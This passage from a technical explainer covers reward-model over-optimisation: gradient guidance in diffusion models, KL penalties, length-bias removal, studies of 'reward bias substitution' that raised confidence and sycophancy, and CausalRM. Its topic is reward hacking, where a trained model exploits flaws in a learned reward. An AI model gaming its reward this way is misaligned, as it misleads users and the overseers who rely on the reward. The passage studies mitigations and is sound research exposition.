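They also tested images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The "true" reward was an image classifier with a randomly chosen final layer, which happened to favour colourful natural scenes. They fitted a reward model to its noisy scores on small photographs, then generated 100 images for each of 25 combinations of target and guidance strength. Higher targets raised the predicted reward but widened the gap between it and the true reward, and the images became more vivid and less realistic. Since the true reward was a network, they could measure it on every image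 without asking people. But we can't tell from this experiment at what target human approval would start to fall.

### Guidance that stays in the subspace

A simpler way to use a reward with an existing diffusion model is to add the reward's gradient at each denoising step. Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, prove that this can push samples out of the data subspace, even though the diffusion model pulls them back towards it at each step. If the reward is linear, w·x, with w perpendicular to the subspace, and the guidance strength stays above some b₀, then the average generated sample is w multiplied by more than 0.08b₀.

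Their alternative first asks what clean input the current noisy one is likely to become. Let x_t be the noisy input and m(x_t) = E[x₀ | x_t] the average clean input x₀ given x_t, which the diffusion model can estimate. The guidance is the downhill gradient, with respect to x_t, of

(y − w·m(x_t))²,

where y is a target reward. By the chain rule, this gradient is a multiple of Jᵀw, where J is the matrix of derivatives of m. If all clean data lie in a subspace, m depends on x_t only through its projection onto that subspace, so Jᵀw lies in the subspace whatever w is. The result holds for any distribution of data within the subspace.

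For normal data, J has a closed form. Suppose x_t = √0.5·x₀ + √0.5·ε, with standard normal noise ε. Along a principal component with variance σ², J multiplies the reward gradient by √0.5·σ²/(0.5σ² + 0.5). This factor is 0.71 for σ = 1, 0.014 for σ = 0.1 and 0 for σ = 0. In the two-variable example, the gradient (1, 0.5) becomes (0.71, 0). Most of the protection therefore remains when the data lie only approximately in a subspace, because guidance is about 50 times weaker along a component with σ = 0.1 than along one with σ = 1.

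Guo and colleagues also describe where repeated guidance leads. For a concave reward and a simplified diffusion model that is linear in its input, the average sample approaches the point in the subspace that maximises

f(x) − (λ/2)(x − x̄)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − x̄),

where x̄ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training data. For a linear reward this point is x̄ + Σw/λ, so a direction with ten times the standard deviation moves 100 times as far for the same slope.

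The usual way of training a language model against a reward has a similar solution. It maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, a measure of how much the distribution of responses has changed. The optimal distribution is proportional to the original one times exp(r/β), where r is the reward. If the original distribution is normal with covariance Σ and r = w·x, the mean moves from x̄ to x̄ + Σw/β. A KL penalty therefore also suppresses movement in directions where the original model's responses hardly vary. But those responses may vary in directions that the reward model's training comparisons never covered, where the penalty offers much less protection.

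Guo and colleagues also ran simulations with the same dimensions, a 16-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space, using a reward whose gradient had a component outside the subspace nine times as long as the component inside it. Look-ahead guidance kept samples much closer to the subspace than adding the plain gradient did, even though the network was far more complex than the theory assumes. When the data came from a unit ball instead of a subspace, look-ahead guidance also kept samples closer to the data at the same reward. The method takes more computation, at 15.8 seconds per iteration for images compared with 4.9 without guidance.

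The term in λ stops the search before it reaches the highest reward. Guo and colleagues treat this as a limitation and remove it by retraining the diffusion model on its own high-reward samples, after which it converges to the maximum of f within the subspace. Reaching this maximum is the right goal if f is the true reward, but if f is a learned score, retraining removes the term that kept the search near the training data. In their simulation, samples also drifted further from the subspace as retraining continued.

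### Where the evidence lies and what moves the score

The data subspace contains the directions that the data provide evidence about, and an analyst can find it without the model. The active subspace contains the directions along which the model's score changes most, whether or not any data support them. In the two-variable example, the data subspace is the u axis, while the score's gradient is (1, 0.5) everywhere, so the active subspace is the line along (0.89, 0.45).

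Restricting the search to the overlap of the active subspace and the data subspace usually leaves no direction to search. The two lines in the example meet only at the origin. In 4,096 dimensions, a 10-dimensional active subspace and a 1,024-dimensional data subspace in general position have no direction in common, because their dimensions add up to less than 4,096.

A workable version first projects the gradients onto the data subspace. If P is this projection, the leading eigenvectors of PCP are the directions within the subspace along which the score changes most. In the example, this gives the u axis, and a search along it with s = 4 reaches a true reward of 4 instead of 0. If the data have no sharp boundary, the covariance-weighted matrix Σ^(1/2)CΣ^(1/2) gives less weight to rarely used directions without excluding them. For a reward model, Σ should come from the differences between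 responses to the same prompt in the preference data.

The projection also gives the share of the mean squared gradient that lies in the data subspace. This share is the sum of the eigenvalues of PCP divided by the sum of the eigenvalues of C. In the example it is 1/1.25, or 80 per cent. A low share is a warning that an unrestricted search would mostly follow slopes that are not supported by any judgement.

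Restricting the search to the data subspace gives up any real improvement outside it. If the learned slope along v were right, the best step of a given length within the subspace would gain 11 per cent less than the best unrestricted step. The loss can be much larger, as in the simulation by Guo and colleagues, where only 1/82 of the squared gradient lay in the subspace and a search confined to it has to go about nine times as far for the same linear gain. A restricted search can still end far from the data, where the score is unreliable, so it also needs a limit on distance, such as a KL penalty or the term in λ.

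### Removing an unwanted direction

Instead of choosing which directions to keep, a developer may remove one, usually length, because reward models often favour long answers. Removing length can mean either deleting its term from the score or making the score uncorrelated with length. Suppose relevance x₁ and length x₂ are standardised and have a correlation of 0.5, and the learned score is x₁ + x₂. Deleting the length term leaves x₁, which does not change with length at fixed relevance but still has a correlation of 0.5 with length. Making the score uncorrelated with length gives x₁ − 0.5x₂, which penalises the longer of two equally relevant answers. If longer answers really are more relevant on average, deleting the term is better.

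Even the first version can have side effects once a language model trains against the edited score. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that removing one bias often redirects optimisation to another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from each response's score, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran 600 training steps from four random seeds at each setting.

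The penalty shortened the responses as intended. It also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty (λ = 0), confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes, not reinforcement learning in general.

The formula for KL-regularised training suggests how a length penalty could make responses more confident. Suppose length and confidence are standardised, normally distributed features with correlation ρ in the original model's responses, and the reward is g₁ · length + g₂ · confidence. Training then shifts average confidence by (g₂ + ρg₁)/β. Let ρ = −0.6, because hedging takes words, with g₂ = 0.1 and β = 1. If g₁ = 0.3, average confidence falls by 0.08. If a length penalty changes g₁ to −0.5, average confidence rises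 by 0.4 instead, although the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

In this calculation, most of the rise comes from the penalty, and it would happen even if the reward model were indifferent to confidence. The drop in accuracy could also be partly mechanical, since shorter answers leave less room for reasoning. Training another copy of the language model on the length penalty alone would separate these effects from a reward model's taste for confident answers. Lamparth and colleagues define substitution by its outcome, so all of these explanations count. Their table of possible outcomes, slightly simplified, compares training before and after the edit:

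| True reward after the edit | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can distinguish successful mitigation, substitution and overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every test response. In the two-variable example, the scores u and u + 0.5v are identical on test data with v = 0, and only a search that changes v reveals the difference. Evaluators can distinguish the outcomes by measuring several features of the responses that the language model produces after training. None of the 30 published mitigation studies that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reports such evidence.

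They recommend optimising at least two language models against the edited reward, by training or by selecting the best of many samples, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) along with accuracy. The training experiment used one small language model and one reward model, so it shows that substitution can happen but not how often.

### Separating many attributes at once

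One response to substitution is to remove all irrelevant attributes together, without naming them. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, introduce CausalRM, which maps the hidden state h to two random vectors. The causal part z_c should contain what determines human preference, and the non-causal part z_n should contain everything else, such as length and flattery. Training combines four components:

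- a linear head predicts preferences from z_c alone;
- a decoder reconstructs h from both parts, so that neither can simply go blank;
- a penalty limits how much information each part carries;
- a second head tries to predict preferences from z_n, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail.

Yang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on mathematics and dialogue, then trained language models against those rewards. They report better reward accuracy, better language models and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy than with earlier methods. Their results are closer to the evidence Lamparth and colleagues ask for, because they optimised against the reward instead of only testing it on fixed comparisons.

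The training objective doesn't guarantee that z_c is causal, however. If people in the dataset preferred longer answers, length helps to predict their preferences. The fourth component then pushes length out of z_n, but reconstruction still requires it, so length tends to end up in z_c, where the reward head can use it. Only the limit on information counteracts this, and it applies to useful and spurious attributes alike. Preference labels alone can't show whether people valued the length or something that came with it.

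In CausalRM, the reward computed from the average of z_c also depends on only one direction of h. That average is a linear function of h and the reward head is linear, so the reward is w·h + b for some w. CausalRM's benefits therefore have to come from a better choice of direction and from changes in the layers below.

### Restricting weight updates

Another safeguard leaves the reward model unchanged and restricts how the language model's weights can change. The developer chooses a set of trusted directions in weight space, for example from training steps on human-checked answers, and projects every later update onto their span. If the columns of B form an orthonormal basis for that span, G is the gradient of the average learned reward with respect to the weights, and η is the step size, the update ηG becomes ηBBᵀG. To first order, the average learned reward then rises by η‖BᵀG‖² instead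 of η‖G‖².

Projecting the reward gradient onto a subspace restricts how a layer's output changes, but does not necessarily keep the model's responses in a data subspace. Consider a layer that multiplies its input c by a weight matrix W, and let g be the gradient of the reward with respect to the layer's output. An ordinary update with learning rate η adds ηgcᵀ to W. If a matrix P first projects g onto a subspace of outputs, the update becomes ηPgcᵀ, which changes the layer's output for another input c′ by ηPg(c·c′). This change lies in the chosen subspace for every prompt, but later layers are nonlinear and can turn it into a change in any direction.

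A trusted direction can still contain an error. If the checked answers were both more accurate and longer than the rest, updates towards accuracy and updates towards length may share a direction, and the projection would then keep both. The developer therefore still needs people to judge the responses that the restricted training produces, including their length and confidence.
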